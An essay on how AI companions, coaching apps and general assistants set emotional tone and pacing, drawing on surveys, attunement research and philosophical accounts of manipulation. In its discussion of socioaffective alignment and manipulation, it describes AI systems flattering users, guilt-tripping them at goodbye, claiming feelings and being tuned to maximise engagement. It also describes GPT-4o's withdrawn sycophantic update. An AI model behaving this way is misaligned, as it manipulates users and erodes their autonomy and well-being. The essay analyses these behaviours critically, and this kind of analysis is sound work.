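# Emotional tone and pacing in AI companions: building trust without manipulation

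## What attunement is and where people meet it in AI

An AI companion is a conversational system that people use for company, emotional support or a continuing relationship, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Paradot, HiWaifu and Replika are sold as companions. Their app-store descriptions, collected in *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), promise "support, companionship, solace", a virtual wife, or a "romantic partner or mentor". A coaching product has the narrower purpose of helping a person reach a goal or change a habit, such as finding work or sleeping better. Makers of general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude designed them mainly for tasks like writing, programming and looking things up, but people also talk to them about their break-ups.

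In each of these settings, attunement means fitting a reply to what the other person feels and needs at that moment, and adjusting when the fit is wrong. Designers work on it through tone and pacing. Tone is the emotional manner of a reply, such as warm, neutral, firm or cheerful. Pacing is the order and speed of moves in a conversation, including when to listen, ask, advise, challenge or wait.

A product's label doesn't reliably show what people use it for. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which draws on a survey of 202 people and 30 interviews with heavy users, describes people using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as a confidant. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that most emotional support from AI begins by accident. Someone asks for help with a tense email, mentions how angry the colleague makes them, gets a warm answer,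 and the conversation turns personal. Part of their evidence is an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. Members of that community are self-selected, but Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports a similar drift in ordinary use, where longer coaching and counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship. Some people will therefore use even a CV helper as a companion, and the team that built it may not know which ones.

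### How many people use AI this way

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, a sample that mirrors the census, conducted before a four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Some 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used a general-purpose assistant (68%), and only 5% had used a system designed for companionship. These last two figures are percentages of the people who reported such use, according to a chart caption in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers the same survey. So of every hundred adults in the sample, about 22 had used something like ChatGPT for support or company, and fewer than two had used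 a companion app.

Other surveys report similar figures, though this is partly a coincidence because they count different things. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular language model users use them for personal and emotional support, which includes help with decisions. In the United States, the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) puts "AI companion users" at 27% of adults who use the internet. Its definition is looser than the British one because it includes anyone who has used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. Product use follows the same pattern, with 83% of that group having used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI, a site for talking with invented characters.

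Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey of Americans and Britons, in which nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds had some experience of chatbots for companionship. That figure includes people who had only tried it. In the same research, fewer than 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher share. Such a bond is closer to what most people imagine when they hear "AI companion".

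Many young people use AI for company and advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% used AI as a companion and 68% asked it for advice. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (OPB, 2026) reports a survey of 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two-thirds used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or in moments of stress, loneliness or anxiety. The two uses overlap in practice. One 15-year-old told the reporter he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK.

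In both surveys, the young people who turned to AI for company or in distress were worse off, lonelier in Gallup's data and in poorer mental health in JED's. Neither survey shows whether the AI use contributed to these problems or followed from them. Either way, this matters to designers because the people who send emotional messages are, on average, having a harder time than users as a whole.

By contrast, in its own logs, Anthropic classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million Claude conversations as affective, meaning that an emotional or psychological need drove the exchange. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%. In a later Anthropic sample, from March and April 2026, people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 38,000 of 639,000 conversations, or 6%. This is a different category that includes money and legal questions, so the two figures do not show that affective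 use doubled.

The figures of a third of adults and 3% of conversations can both be right, mostly because a person who asks for comfort four times a year may ask for recipes and spreadsheet formulas every day. The log figures are probably also too low. A classifier built to find conversations driven by emotional need will tend to miss the tense email with two angry sentences in the middle, which Shi and colleagues consider the typical case.

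### Attunement in human care

The term "attunement" comes from research on infants. In *The Interpersonal World of the Infant* (1985), the psychiatrist Daniel Stern described a nine-month-old girl who gets hold of a toy and lets out a delighted "aaah". Her mother answers with a shimmy of the upper body that lasts as long as the cry. She matches the intensity and timing of the girl's feeling without copying what she did, which lets the girl know that her mother understood the feeling. Adults do the same with words, but text removes most of the cues they use, such as facial expression, voice and silence. It leaves the choice of words, the length of the reply and the order in which things are said.

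Someone might write to a coaching app late at night, "I didn't get the job. I feel stupid for having hoped." The message contains an event, a feeling about the event, and a harsher feeling about having had the first one. It contains no question or request.

A human counsellor would read the late-night message in the context of an existing relationship. Psychotherapists call this relationship the therapeutic alliance. The standard account, a 1979 paper by the psychologist Edward Bordin, divides it into three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on the tasks for reaching them, and a bond of trust and liking. Discussions of AI focus mostly on the bond, since it is the part that warm language most obviously imitates. The other two parts matter at least as much for the late-night message. If the person and the coach have agreed to aim for a new job by spring and two applications a week, a well-timed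 mention of the next application is part of work they chose together, but without such an agreement it is an intrusion. A general assistant has no intake session for agreeing on goals and tasks, and a coaching app has one only if somebody designed it.

The basic technique is active listening, a term the psychologists Carl Rogers and Richard Farson introduced in 1957. The listener attends to the feeling as well as the content, restates in new words what the person seems to mean, and leaves room for correction. A reply to the job message might be, "You'd let yourself want this one, and now you feel embarrassed that you did." The listener learns something if the person corrects a wrong guess, and the person usually goes on talking after a right one.

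Reflection of this kind works even when it comes from a program with no understanding. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist. It searched each sentence for keywords and swapped the pronouns, so that "my boyfriend made me come here" became "your boyfriend made you come here". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. This is only an anecdote, but it was the first sign that simple reflection by a program invites people to confide.

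Such exchanges build trust, which can be of two kinds. In a 1995 study of managers and their colleagues, Daniel McAllister separated cognitive trust, which rests on judged competence, from affective trust, which rests on feeling cared for. A person can have either without the other, as with a skilled but cold surgeon or a devoted friend who gives bad investment advice. People who use AI for personal matters report some of each. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 46% had a lot of or complete trust in the information and advice they got from AI, and 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being. That more than a third see any care in AI is more striking than the gap between the figures, which means little because the questions were worded differently.

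Affective trust is a problem for designers because tone alone might raise it without any change in the quality of the advice. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly. Personalised replies created a familiarity that helped build their trust. The systems' uniformly personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to add to that familiarity, and also to make people less inclined to keep in mind that they were talking to a machine. With 24 volunteers, the study can only suggest a mechanism.

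A larger study, *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,343 active users in seven countries. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to behave well, and measures trust separately from the practical benefits users see. The survey asked separately how well a system understands a feeling, how far it seems to share the feeling, and how human it seems. Users' answers did not distinguish between these qualities, so the researchers treat them as one, which they call humanlikeness, and it predicted trust. If this holds up, it will be hard to design a system that users see as understanding without their also seeing it as somewhat like a person. Not everyone needs trust to start using these systems. Among older and poorer users, practical benefits such as round-the-clock availability explained how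 much they used the systems, and trust explained little. The data are self-reports from a single point in time, so they show what is associated with trust but not what causes it.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Three failures recur in the design of these systems. Each reply below to the late-night message contains only one of them, so the three are easier to tell apart.

*Emotional bypassing* means moving a person past a feeling, by reassurance, reframing or advice, before anyone has acknowledged it. A bypassing reply to the message would be, "You're not stupid at all. One day you'll be glad this door closed." The reply is gentle and demands nothing, but it contradicts the only feeling the person named and skips ahead to a day when that feeling will have gone. The term comes from "spiritual bypassing", which the American psychotherapist John Welwood coined in the early 1980s for a habit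 he saw among Western Buddhists, himself included, of using spiritual ideas and practices to avoid unresolved emotional wounds. The everyday version, such as saying "Everything happens for a reason", doesn't have to involve spirituality.

AI research seldom uses the term "attunement". Researchers instead measure proxies, such as whether a reply gives advice too early or names the feeling before turning to solutions. These proxies are useful, but they miss some failures. For example, the reply about the closed door would pass a test for premature advice because it contains no advice.

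*Pushiness* means pressing advice, action, disclosure or closeness on a person who has not asked for it or is not ready. An AI companion might say, "That hurts, and of course you'd hoped. Now open your CV. I want two applications out before you sleep." The first sentence is good listening, but the rest pushes a coach's agenda late at night. William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, the psychologists who developed the counselling method called motivational interviewing, call the impulse behind this the righting reflex, the helper's urge to fix whatever looks wrong in another person's life. They argue that people who hesitate over a change usually know the arguments for and against it already. When the helper argues for the change, the person is left to argue against it, and the more they do so, the more they resist the change. Training that rewards helpful-looking answers can produce the same kind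 of reply from a language model, even though the model has no urge to fix anyone.

*Tone mismatch* means a manner that does not fit the person's state or the task. Suppose someone says they feel silly about their job hunt, and an AI companion replies, "Oof, job hunting, am I right?! Totally normal to feel silly about it, champ! Want to tell me more?" The reply acknowledges the feeling and offers to listen without pressing, but its tone is awful. The phrase "tone mismatch" has no founding author, but Stern studied something very close to it, which he called misattunement. One mother in his research usually jiggled her baby son in time with his excitement as he played, and he kept playing. When Stern asked her to jiggle him more slowly or faster than felt right to her, the boy stopped and looked round.

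No single manner avoids the third failure for long, because people do not stay in one state. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) describes users who move among venting, reflecting, rethinking a situation, seeking company and solving practical problems as part of everyday coping. The person who wrote at midnight may want help with their CV by breakfast. A reply that would have suited them at one point can cause a rupture (a strain in the working relationship) an hour later.

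### Where a model's tone comes from

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing, so it can continue a conversation in the manner of a priest or a drill sergeant. Developers narrow that range in stages. They fine-tune the model on sample conversations to make similar replies more probable; if the samples open with sympathy, the model's replies will too. In training on human preferences, raters compare two replies to the same message, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind that raters prefer. Finally, the company running the product places written instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation ("You are a supportive career coach. Keep replies short."). Users can add their own instructions. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 28% of AI companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them.

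A company that sells a coaching app often rents its model from a large laboratory and controls only the prompt. The model's habits come from its training, so a prompt that asks for patience has to work against whatever the raters rewarded. Raters generally judge one reply at a time, which favours replies that include everything. The model therefore tends to put sympathy, reassurance and a five-point plan in the same message, where a person would have written one sentence and waited.

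Kirk and colleagues point out more broadly that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, although people then talk to those models for months. A rater who compares two answers to the message about the job can tell which is nicer to read, but not which one the sender would be glad of a month later, or whether the nicer one keeps the sender coming back every night.

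## Deciding where rapport becomes manipulation

A high return rate doesn't by itself show that an AI companion is manipulative, since people return often to good friends as well as to slot machines. The wording of its replies isn't conclusive either. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) points out that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair complaint. Klenk concludes that software is unlikely to detect manipulation reliably from text alone, because the difference depends on why the speaker chose those words. This is a problem for auditors, who often have little more than transcripts.

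Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons to weigh, and coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists ten tactics that fall in between, including charm, guilt, nagging and threatening to sulk. An AI companion could use any of them. But some influence of this kind is harmless, such as dressing well for an interview, so a designer needs another way to tell manipulation from ordinary tact.

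### Hidden influence, trickery and carelessness

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats secrecy as the mark of manipulation. It defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by "targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". For example, an AI companion might send its warmest messages after eleven at night because its data show that the user is loneliest then. The user sees the messages but doesn't know why they arrive at that hour, and so can't take the reason into account when deciding whether to reply. Susser and colleagues consider this kind of damage to autonomy the deepest harm of manipulation, worse than any money the user loses.

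Their account gives designers a definite task, which is to tell people what they are doing. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that this isn't enough. One counterexample comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Her father hides nothing, yet his behaviour looks manipulative. Defenders of the secrecy account can reply that Janice knew what her father was doing, so the decision was still her own, even if she made it for bad reasons.

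Klenk's other objection is harder to answer. If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices it, so the easiest remedy is to train users to notice it. A company could then leave its AI companion unchanged and publish a guide to AI literacy.

Robert Noggle looks instead at the state the influence leaves a person in. In a 1996 paper, he described manipulative action as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, attention when it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, and an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation. This account fits AI companions well because they influence users largely through emotion. A companion can make a user feel guilty about an evening out with friends without saying anything false, but the guilt is misplaced because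 the user has wronged nobody. The same standard allows comfort. When someone who didn't get a job feels stupid for having hoped, a reply that eases the shame brings the emotion closer to what the facts warrant.

Philosophers in this camp disagree about whose standard determines whether a mental state is faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, influencers must be trying to induce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. A founder who sincerely believes that an app loves its users would therefore not be tricking them by having it tell them so. Others, including Jason Hanna, apply an objective standard, under which the founder's sincerity would not matter. Pressure is also hard for the theory to explain, because nagging can wear a person down without causing any false belief or misplaced feeling. In 2025 Noggle extended the theory to cover pressure, proposing that it works by getting people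 to act against their better judgement, as when someone who means to go to sleep answers one more message. Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, acknowledges there that other philosophers may not accept this extension.

In the 2021 paper, Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, trying to get someone to do, think or feel something is manipulative if the influencer disregards whether the method shows that person any reasons that exist for it. Even if the person has excellent reasons, the influence is manipulative unless the influencer chose the method because it would reveal them. Klenk's example is Headspace, a meditation app that sends reminders to be mindful. The reminders aren't manipulative if the designers chose them because they show users why a pause would do them good. But if the designers would have sent them anyway to raise engagement, the reminders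 are manipulative, even though users can see them and might benefit from meditating. Klenk later replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because manipulators often plan with great care and neglect only whether their method reveals reasons.

The drawback of this account is its breadth, since it covers a great deal of advertising and also parents who use whatever works to get a small child into a coat. Klenk accepts this and treats "manipulation" as a neutral term, so whether it is wrong remains a separate question. Shlomo Cohen goes further in a 2025 book. He counts it as manipulation to soothe someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly, and he denies that manipulation is even typically bad. A designer who agreed with Cohen would find most good tone manipulative and would need another standard to identify the acceptable cases.

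Most philosophers presume that manipulation is wrong, though other considerations can outweigh that presumption. Good results don't simply cancel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a friend out of going back to an abusive partner. He is probably justified, but it would still have been better to find another way. Coaching products routinely face a milder version of this problem. Klenk imagines a health assistant that checks a user's purchases and comments, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." If the user then ate better, that would not show the comment was acceptable, especially if a plain reminder of the user's own goal would have worked.

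### When nobody intended the influence

A companion may become clingy without anyone at the company deciding that it should. The encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tests variations of an interface and keeps whatever raises engagement. This process can settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen them. Training a language model on raters' preferences works in much the same way, except that it selects among replies instead of interface features.

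The secrecy account partly covers this case, because whether an influence is hidden depends on what the target can find out, not on what anyone intended. But Susser and colleagues define manipulation as a *use* of technology, which suggests that someone is using it, and the obvious candidate is the company.

Noggle's account gives a different answer because it covers only intentional influence, as Werner (2024) notes in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*. On that view, if a language model has no intentions, it can't manipulate anyone, although its makers can manipulate people through it. Klenk considers this a serious gap. He gives the example of a marketer who lets automated tests install the winning design on a website without looking at it. The marketer wanted sales and never meant to trick anybody, so the website can end up with a manipulative design that nobody intended.

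The account of manipulation as carelessness is easier to apply to machines, because one can ask what function a reply serves instead of what anyone intended. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* makes this point about websites, whose designs can serve a function that no person or group intended. On this account, a reply is manipulative if the system produces it because similar replies kept people talking, whether or not they gave anyone a reason to talk. In 2024 Klenk described models tuned for effective influence as a likely future development. Preference training already comes close, since it favours replies that raters like, and raters can like a reply for reasons unrelated to whether it helps the user think.

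This threatens to make everything a language model writes manipulative, which Klenk concedes would not help anyone separate good uses from bad. In 2021 Klenk had doubted that machines could aim to reveal reasons, arguing that most of them couldn't comprehend causality. That premise looks weak for current models, which routinely explain causes and reasons. A more useful suggestion from the 2024 paper is to compare what a system wrote with what it would have written if its aim had been to show this user the relevant reasons. A developer could approximate this by giving the same model that instruction and comparing the two replies. A gap between them would suggest manipulation but not prove it, since two replies can differ for harmless reasons.

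The encyclopedia entry sets out several other positions, including that technology exerts only "manipulation-like" influence. The most practical one blames designers who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulative behaviour, whether or not they foresaw it. It puts the duty on people who can change the product, and it doesn't require anyone to settle what a language model intends. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that we should hold AI-generated content to higher standards for both deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to humans, given the scale on which AI could do both.

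### The objection that simulated care always deceives

Some warm replies are acceptable under each of these accounts, but very few are under an older line of criticism. Weizenbaum, who built ELIZA, wrote in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was more alarmed that some psychiatrists wanted to treat patients with such programs. He held that computers should not take over work that rests on respect, understanding and love, however well they did it.

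The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the objection its sharpest form in a 2002 paper on robot pets. He argued that to get much benefit from a robot dog, its owner has to believe, at some level, that it can return affection, so the benefit depends on a delusion. In his view, people have a duty, if a modest one, to see the world accurately, and a manufacturer who profits from their failure to do so does wrong even when they are happier for it. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, reached a similar view from fieldwork. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes an elderly woman, estranged from her son, who comforted a robot seal and felt comforted in turn. Turkle found the scene disturbing because the woman was confiding in something that could understand none of it.

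The psychologist Anat Perry argued in 2023 that human empathy is valuable because it takes effort and people have a limited supply of it. Someone who listens to you at midnight has chosen to give some of it to you. An AI companion gives the same attention to anyone at any hour and gives up nothing to do so. It may say "I'm here for you" in the same words as a friend, but those words don't show that you matter to somebody.

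Together these arguments make a strong case. The comfort in "I care about you" comes from the belief that someone cares. If nobody does, that belief is false, however pleasant its effects. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of harm "process harm", which lies in how a system influences someone rather than in the outcome. The paper holds that deception always involves a lot of process harm because it circumvents rational decision-making.

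Labeling the companion as an AI wouldn't fully answer the objection. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy with ELIZA even though she knew it was a program. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig, 2026) borrows media scholar Simone Natale's term "banal deception" for such mild, everyday illusions, which users help to keep up. Because users take part, the paper proposes adding friction to chatbots and improving awareness and enforcement, instead of relying on people to recognize the illusion.

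### What the defenders of empathic AI reply

Michael Inzlicht and three colleagues answered the critics in a 2024 article, *In praise of empathic AI*. They agree that AI feels nothing. But unlike humans, it can express empathy without getting tired or favouring its own group, and they argue that this can improve people's lives even when they know the empathy comes from an AI. If they are right, Sparrow's premise is false, because the benefit doesn't depend on a delusion.

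In an experiment published in 2024 by Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak, AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written replies did, but labeling a reply as AI-written made them feel less heard. So some of the comfort comes from the words themselves, and some seems to depend on thinking that a person wrote them.

This suggests that the objection's strength depends on what a reply contains. A reply that names someone's embarrassment at having hoped for a job can help because it is accurate, just as a novel or a diary can help a reader without their having to believe that the book cares about them. "I've missed you" works only if the user at least half believes it. Sparrow's argument is therefore strong against relationship-seeking, where a system invites a bond, for instance by claiming feelings. It is much weaker against simply reflecting what someone has said.

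Defenders also argue that adults should be free to choose. Adults cry at films and fall for characters in novels, so it would be condescending to forbid them a partner they know to be fictional. The philosopher Sarah Buss made a related argument about human relationships in 2005. She wrote that manipulation and deception pervade ordinary life and are often "quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is courtship, and she denies that an autonomous person would want to rule out all such influence.

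The argument from choice is a good reason not to ban AI companions for adults who understand what they are. It is a weaker defence of any particular design, because agreeing to use a companion doesn't mean agreeing to every tactic it uses. The argument also relies on a choice made at the beginning. Unlike a film, an AI companion adapts to the person using it, and months of conversation can change what that person wants.

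### When the relationship changes what people want

*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) builds its argument on this last point. In the usual way of aligning an AI system, people specify or demonstrate what they want and then judge whether the system provides it. Researchers make this workable by assuming that what people want is stable, fixed in advance and independent of the system. None of this holds in a continuing relationship, because the system influences both what the user wants and how the user judges its success in providing it.

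Suppose someone starts using an AI companion in January to gain the confidence to go out more. By June, they give their highest ratings to conversations that make them feel fine about staying in. Both preferences are sincere, but the companion helped produce the later one. A developer who trains on the June ratings will get a system that this user rates very highly but that no longer helps them gain the confidence they wanted. Developers therefore can't train for present approval alone. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues call the alternative *socioaffective alignment*, which means aligning a system with people's goals while accounting for how the system and user shape each other.

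They call the corresponding failure "social reward hacking". In AI safety, reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in a way that defeats its purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to make more mess to clean up. The social version uses relational cues, such as flattery, to win ratings, disclosures or longer conversations while harming the user's long-term well-being. Some developers seem untroubled by this. The paper quotes Replika's chief executive on a product that is always there and never criticises: "how can you not fall in love with that?" But the paper's main concern is cases in which neither the system nor the user intends the outcome. Its opening example is a blogger who chatted for hours without breaks and fell in love with an AI system despite having no wish to.

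They use Basic Psychological Needs Theory to say what should replace approval. The theory holds that people do well when they experience competence, autonomy and relatedness, and the paper describes a dilemma for each need.

Competence, the experience of mastering something, creates a conflict between a person's present and future interests. A companion that drafts every difficult message gives the user what they want today but may leave them no better at difficult conversations. The paper suggests deliberate friction, such as small obstacles to asking for help, so that people keep up their skills.

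It can be difficult to know which of a user's choices are still autonomous. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so a warm tone can make a system's opinions more persuasive even on matters that have nothing to do with feelings, such as which job to take. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues admit that it remains hard in practice to tell a legitimate change of preference from undue influence.

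Relatedness is the sense of belonging and connection. AI companionship may supply some of it and ease loneliness, but it may also make human company harder for someone who gets used to a partner that never needs a compromise. Lonely people tend to become more attached to AI, so they could fall into a cycle of relying on it more and seeing other people less.

The theory is more useful for deciding what to watch than for deciding what to do. It gives designers reason to check whether users are getting better at things, making their own choices and keeping up with friends, but it doesn't show how to weigh loneliness tonight against practice with people next month. It also invites paternalism. A developer who overrides users' requests to serve needs it has decided they have is close to the well-meaning manipulator in the encyclopedia's example. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues partly address this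 worry. They would have a system press for change only by rational persuasion and only if the user seeks it, and they want tools that help people recognise patterns in the relationship that they wouldn't endorse if they saw them. That makes the user's own informed reflection the standard. A long relationship can influence that reflection too, but it is still a better standard than the user's rating of this evening's conversation or the developer's idea of a good life.

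### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies have written rules that resemble this standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". An October 2025 revision added a section on real-world ties, which directs models to support users' connections with other people and to avoid language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Neither business customers nor users can override this section. The Model Spec also tells models not to flatter users or make confident claims about having or lacking feelings.

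Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, permits warmth and emotional support but rules out optimising for engagement or reliance. It compares the right sort of engagement to that of a trusted friend, whom people return to because the friend does them good, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so a user who wants working code needn't learn to program. Claude may give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing an interest in the person's other sources of support. The constitution's rule of thumb for manipulation, which is close to the secrecy account, is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

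These rules guide behaviour but don't guarantee it. In February 2025 the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, yet in April OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people. A policy against optimising for engagement is also hard for outsiders to verify, since a company can reward a model for something that correlates with engagement, such as thumbs-up ratings.

### A working test

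Designers have to act before philosophers agree on what manipulation is, but they can check for the different warning signs described in each account. Four questions are enough for most decisions about tone and pacing.

- **Whose interest does it serve?** This comes from Klenk's account and from the worry about social reward hacking. The useful form of the question is counterfactual: would the team keep this line if it helped users but shortened their sessions?
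- **Would it survive disclosure?** Write down the real reason for the line in one sentence and imagine the user reading it. The line survives if the user would still accept it, which is different from its still working. Klenk describes a marketing expert who, as she nears thirty, sees through the baby-product advertisements aimed at her and starts to doubt her decision not to have children anyway.
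- **Can the person refuse?** This question covers pressure, including the guilt that some companions apply when a user says goodbye. Refusing should cost the user nothing, in feeling as well as in money.
- **Does it state anything false?** Claimed feelings and invented memories belong here. So do false suggestions without words, such as a staged pause that makes a system appear to be thinking.

No single question is enough to identify manipulation. The health assistant that shames people about their meals might serve their interests, and a company might willingly disclose the tactic, but the shaming makes refusal painful. Some users might even agree to be shamed, and Klenk leaves open whether such consent makes manipulation permissible. A sensible default is to let people ask for a tougher coach and cancel that request at any time without an argument.

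The test also covers only one line or habit at a time, so a companion could pass on every line while its user slowly drops their friends. Catching that requires following people over months. Legal standards also differ from this test, so a design that passes isn't necessarily legal.

### One sentence in three settings

Take the sentence "I'm glad you told me."

A user of a coaching app admits to having sent no job applications for two weeks, and the app replies without scolding. The designers wrote the reply that way because people who expect a scolding hide their setbacks, which makes it impossible to help them. The app explains this when users sign up.

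Halfway through a question about a spreadsheet, a user might tell a general assistant that their father died last week. The model learned its reply in training rather than from a script someone wrote, because raters preferred replies of that kind.

A user of a companion app types that they ought to sleep, then confides something they've never told anyone. The app replies with a sentence that an automated test selected because users who saw it at such moments talked for longer and were more likely to renew their subscriptions.

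| Account | Coaching app | General assistant | Companion app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Not manipulative, since users know why the line is there | Doubtful: users can't learn why it appears, but it exploits no weakness | Manipulative until the company tells users about the test |
| Trickery | Not manipulative, if the designers only want to relieve a needless fear | Not manipulative, since nobody intended anything | Manipulative only if someone meant to induce a misplaced feeling |
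| Carelessness | Not manipulative, since the line shows users a reason to be open | Possibly manipulative, if the line is there only because raters liked it | Manipulative, even after the company tells users |
| Simulated care as deception | Deceptive, if users take "glad" literally | Deceptive, if users take "glad" literally | Deceptive, if users take "glad" literally |

The accounts disagree most instructively about the companion app. Under Noggle's original version of the trickery account, a team that never thought about its users' feelings is less to blame than a team that did, which gives companies a poor incentive. Under the secrecy account, a paragraph in the settings menu might be enough to clear the app of manipulation. Only the carelessness account places the blame where most people would, on how the company chose the sentence.

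People would hear "glad" as a polite formula from a shop assistant, but they may take it literally from an AI companion, since many users already believe that AI cares about them. No developer can honestly vouch that a language model is glad, so it is safer to drop the claim. The coaching app could say "Thanks for telling me. We can plan from where you are now," and lose almost nothing. The general assistant could write "I'm sorry about your father. The spreadsheet can wait if you'd like to talk about him." Few people would read "I'm sorry" as a report of an inner state, because it is a conventional way to offer condolences, and the offer to talk is easy to decline.

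With those changes, the coaching app passes all four questions. The general assistant probably passes too, though its developer would have to check what the raters rewarded before answering the question about interest. The companion app still fails. Its company could swap in "Thanks for telling me", which is honest, but if it chooses the new line using the same automated test and for the same reason, the line still serves the company's interest in keeping a tired person awake. A transcript would show a polite and truthful reply, so an auditor would need the company's test records, reward criteria and system prompts to find the problem.

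## Matching tone to the person and the situation

A reply can pass all four of those questions and still be wrong for the person who gets it. Without being manipulative, it can give a plan for handling a manager to someone who wanted to complain, or three paragraphs of sympathy to someone who wanted the plan. The first step in choosing a tone is to find out what kind of reply the person wants.

Psychologists distinguish venting from asking for advice. People who vent want to express a feeling and have someone acknowledge it, and they may want nothing else. People who ask for advice are more composed and want a solution. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compares how the same people write in each case, using 178,858 Reddit posts by 14,040 people who had posted in both venting and advice forums. They used more all-or-nothing language and many more words of distress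 when venting, and wrote more tentatively and reasoned more when asking for advice. The gap in all-or-nothing language was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is easy to detect across thousands of posts, but many single messages could still be either.

The late-night message from earlier ("I didn't get the job. I feel stupid for having hoped.") reads like venting, since the sender judges themselves harshly and doesn't ask for anything. But they might want help with the next application and be too embarrassed to ask.

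### Burleson's scale of comforting messages

The communication scholar Brant Burleson ranked attempts at comfort by how *person-centred* they are, meaning how far they acknowledge the other person's feelings, treat them as legitimate and help the person make sense of them. His scale has nine levels in three bands. *What to Say When Seeking Support Online* uses the scale to code replies to someone asking for support. Here is a reply from each band to the late-night message.

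- Low: "It's one job. There's no point getting upset about it." This denies that the feeling is legitimate.
- Middle: "I'm sorry, that's rough. They probably had hundreds of applicants." The sympathy and the explanation recognise the feeling only by implication.
- High: "That stings. You have to hope a little to apply at all, and now the hoping feels like the mistake." This puts the feeling into words and gives a reason for it.

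The high reply doesn't agree that the person was stupid. It also gives no advice, and researchers using the scale tend to place advice near the bottom when it replaces comfort. *Consoling the Bereaved* describes a study in which 105 bereaved young adults generally found advice and attempts to minimise their feelings unhelpful. They preferred people who were present, willing to listen and openly concerned.

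Aiming for the top band in every message would be a mistake. *Mapping the terrain of person-centered supportive conversations* analysed 223 conversations turn by turn, with listeners trained to be low, moderate or high on the scale. Even in the conversations with highly person-centred listeners, only 24% of turns reached the top band. A language model can easily produce a top-band sentence every time, which may be part of why its sympathy sounds scripted.

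### How much emotion people want

Huang, Xu and Hong (2026), in *How Would You Like Your AI to Respond?*, adapted Burleson's scale to chatbots. Their 51 participants read twelve situations, from a promotion to the death of a loved one, and chose among three ready-made replies to each. The non-emotional reply kept to the facts without dismissing the feeling, the moderate one added brief sympathy, and the deep one took the person's perspective and expressed strong empathy. The researchers kept the length and the amount of advice as similar as they could. Most evaluations are less careful and confuse the content of a reply with its tone, as Moshirpour, Moshirpour and Sun argue in *Mental Health Chatbots*.

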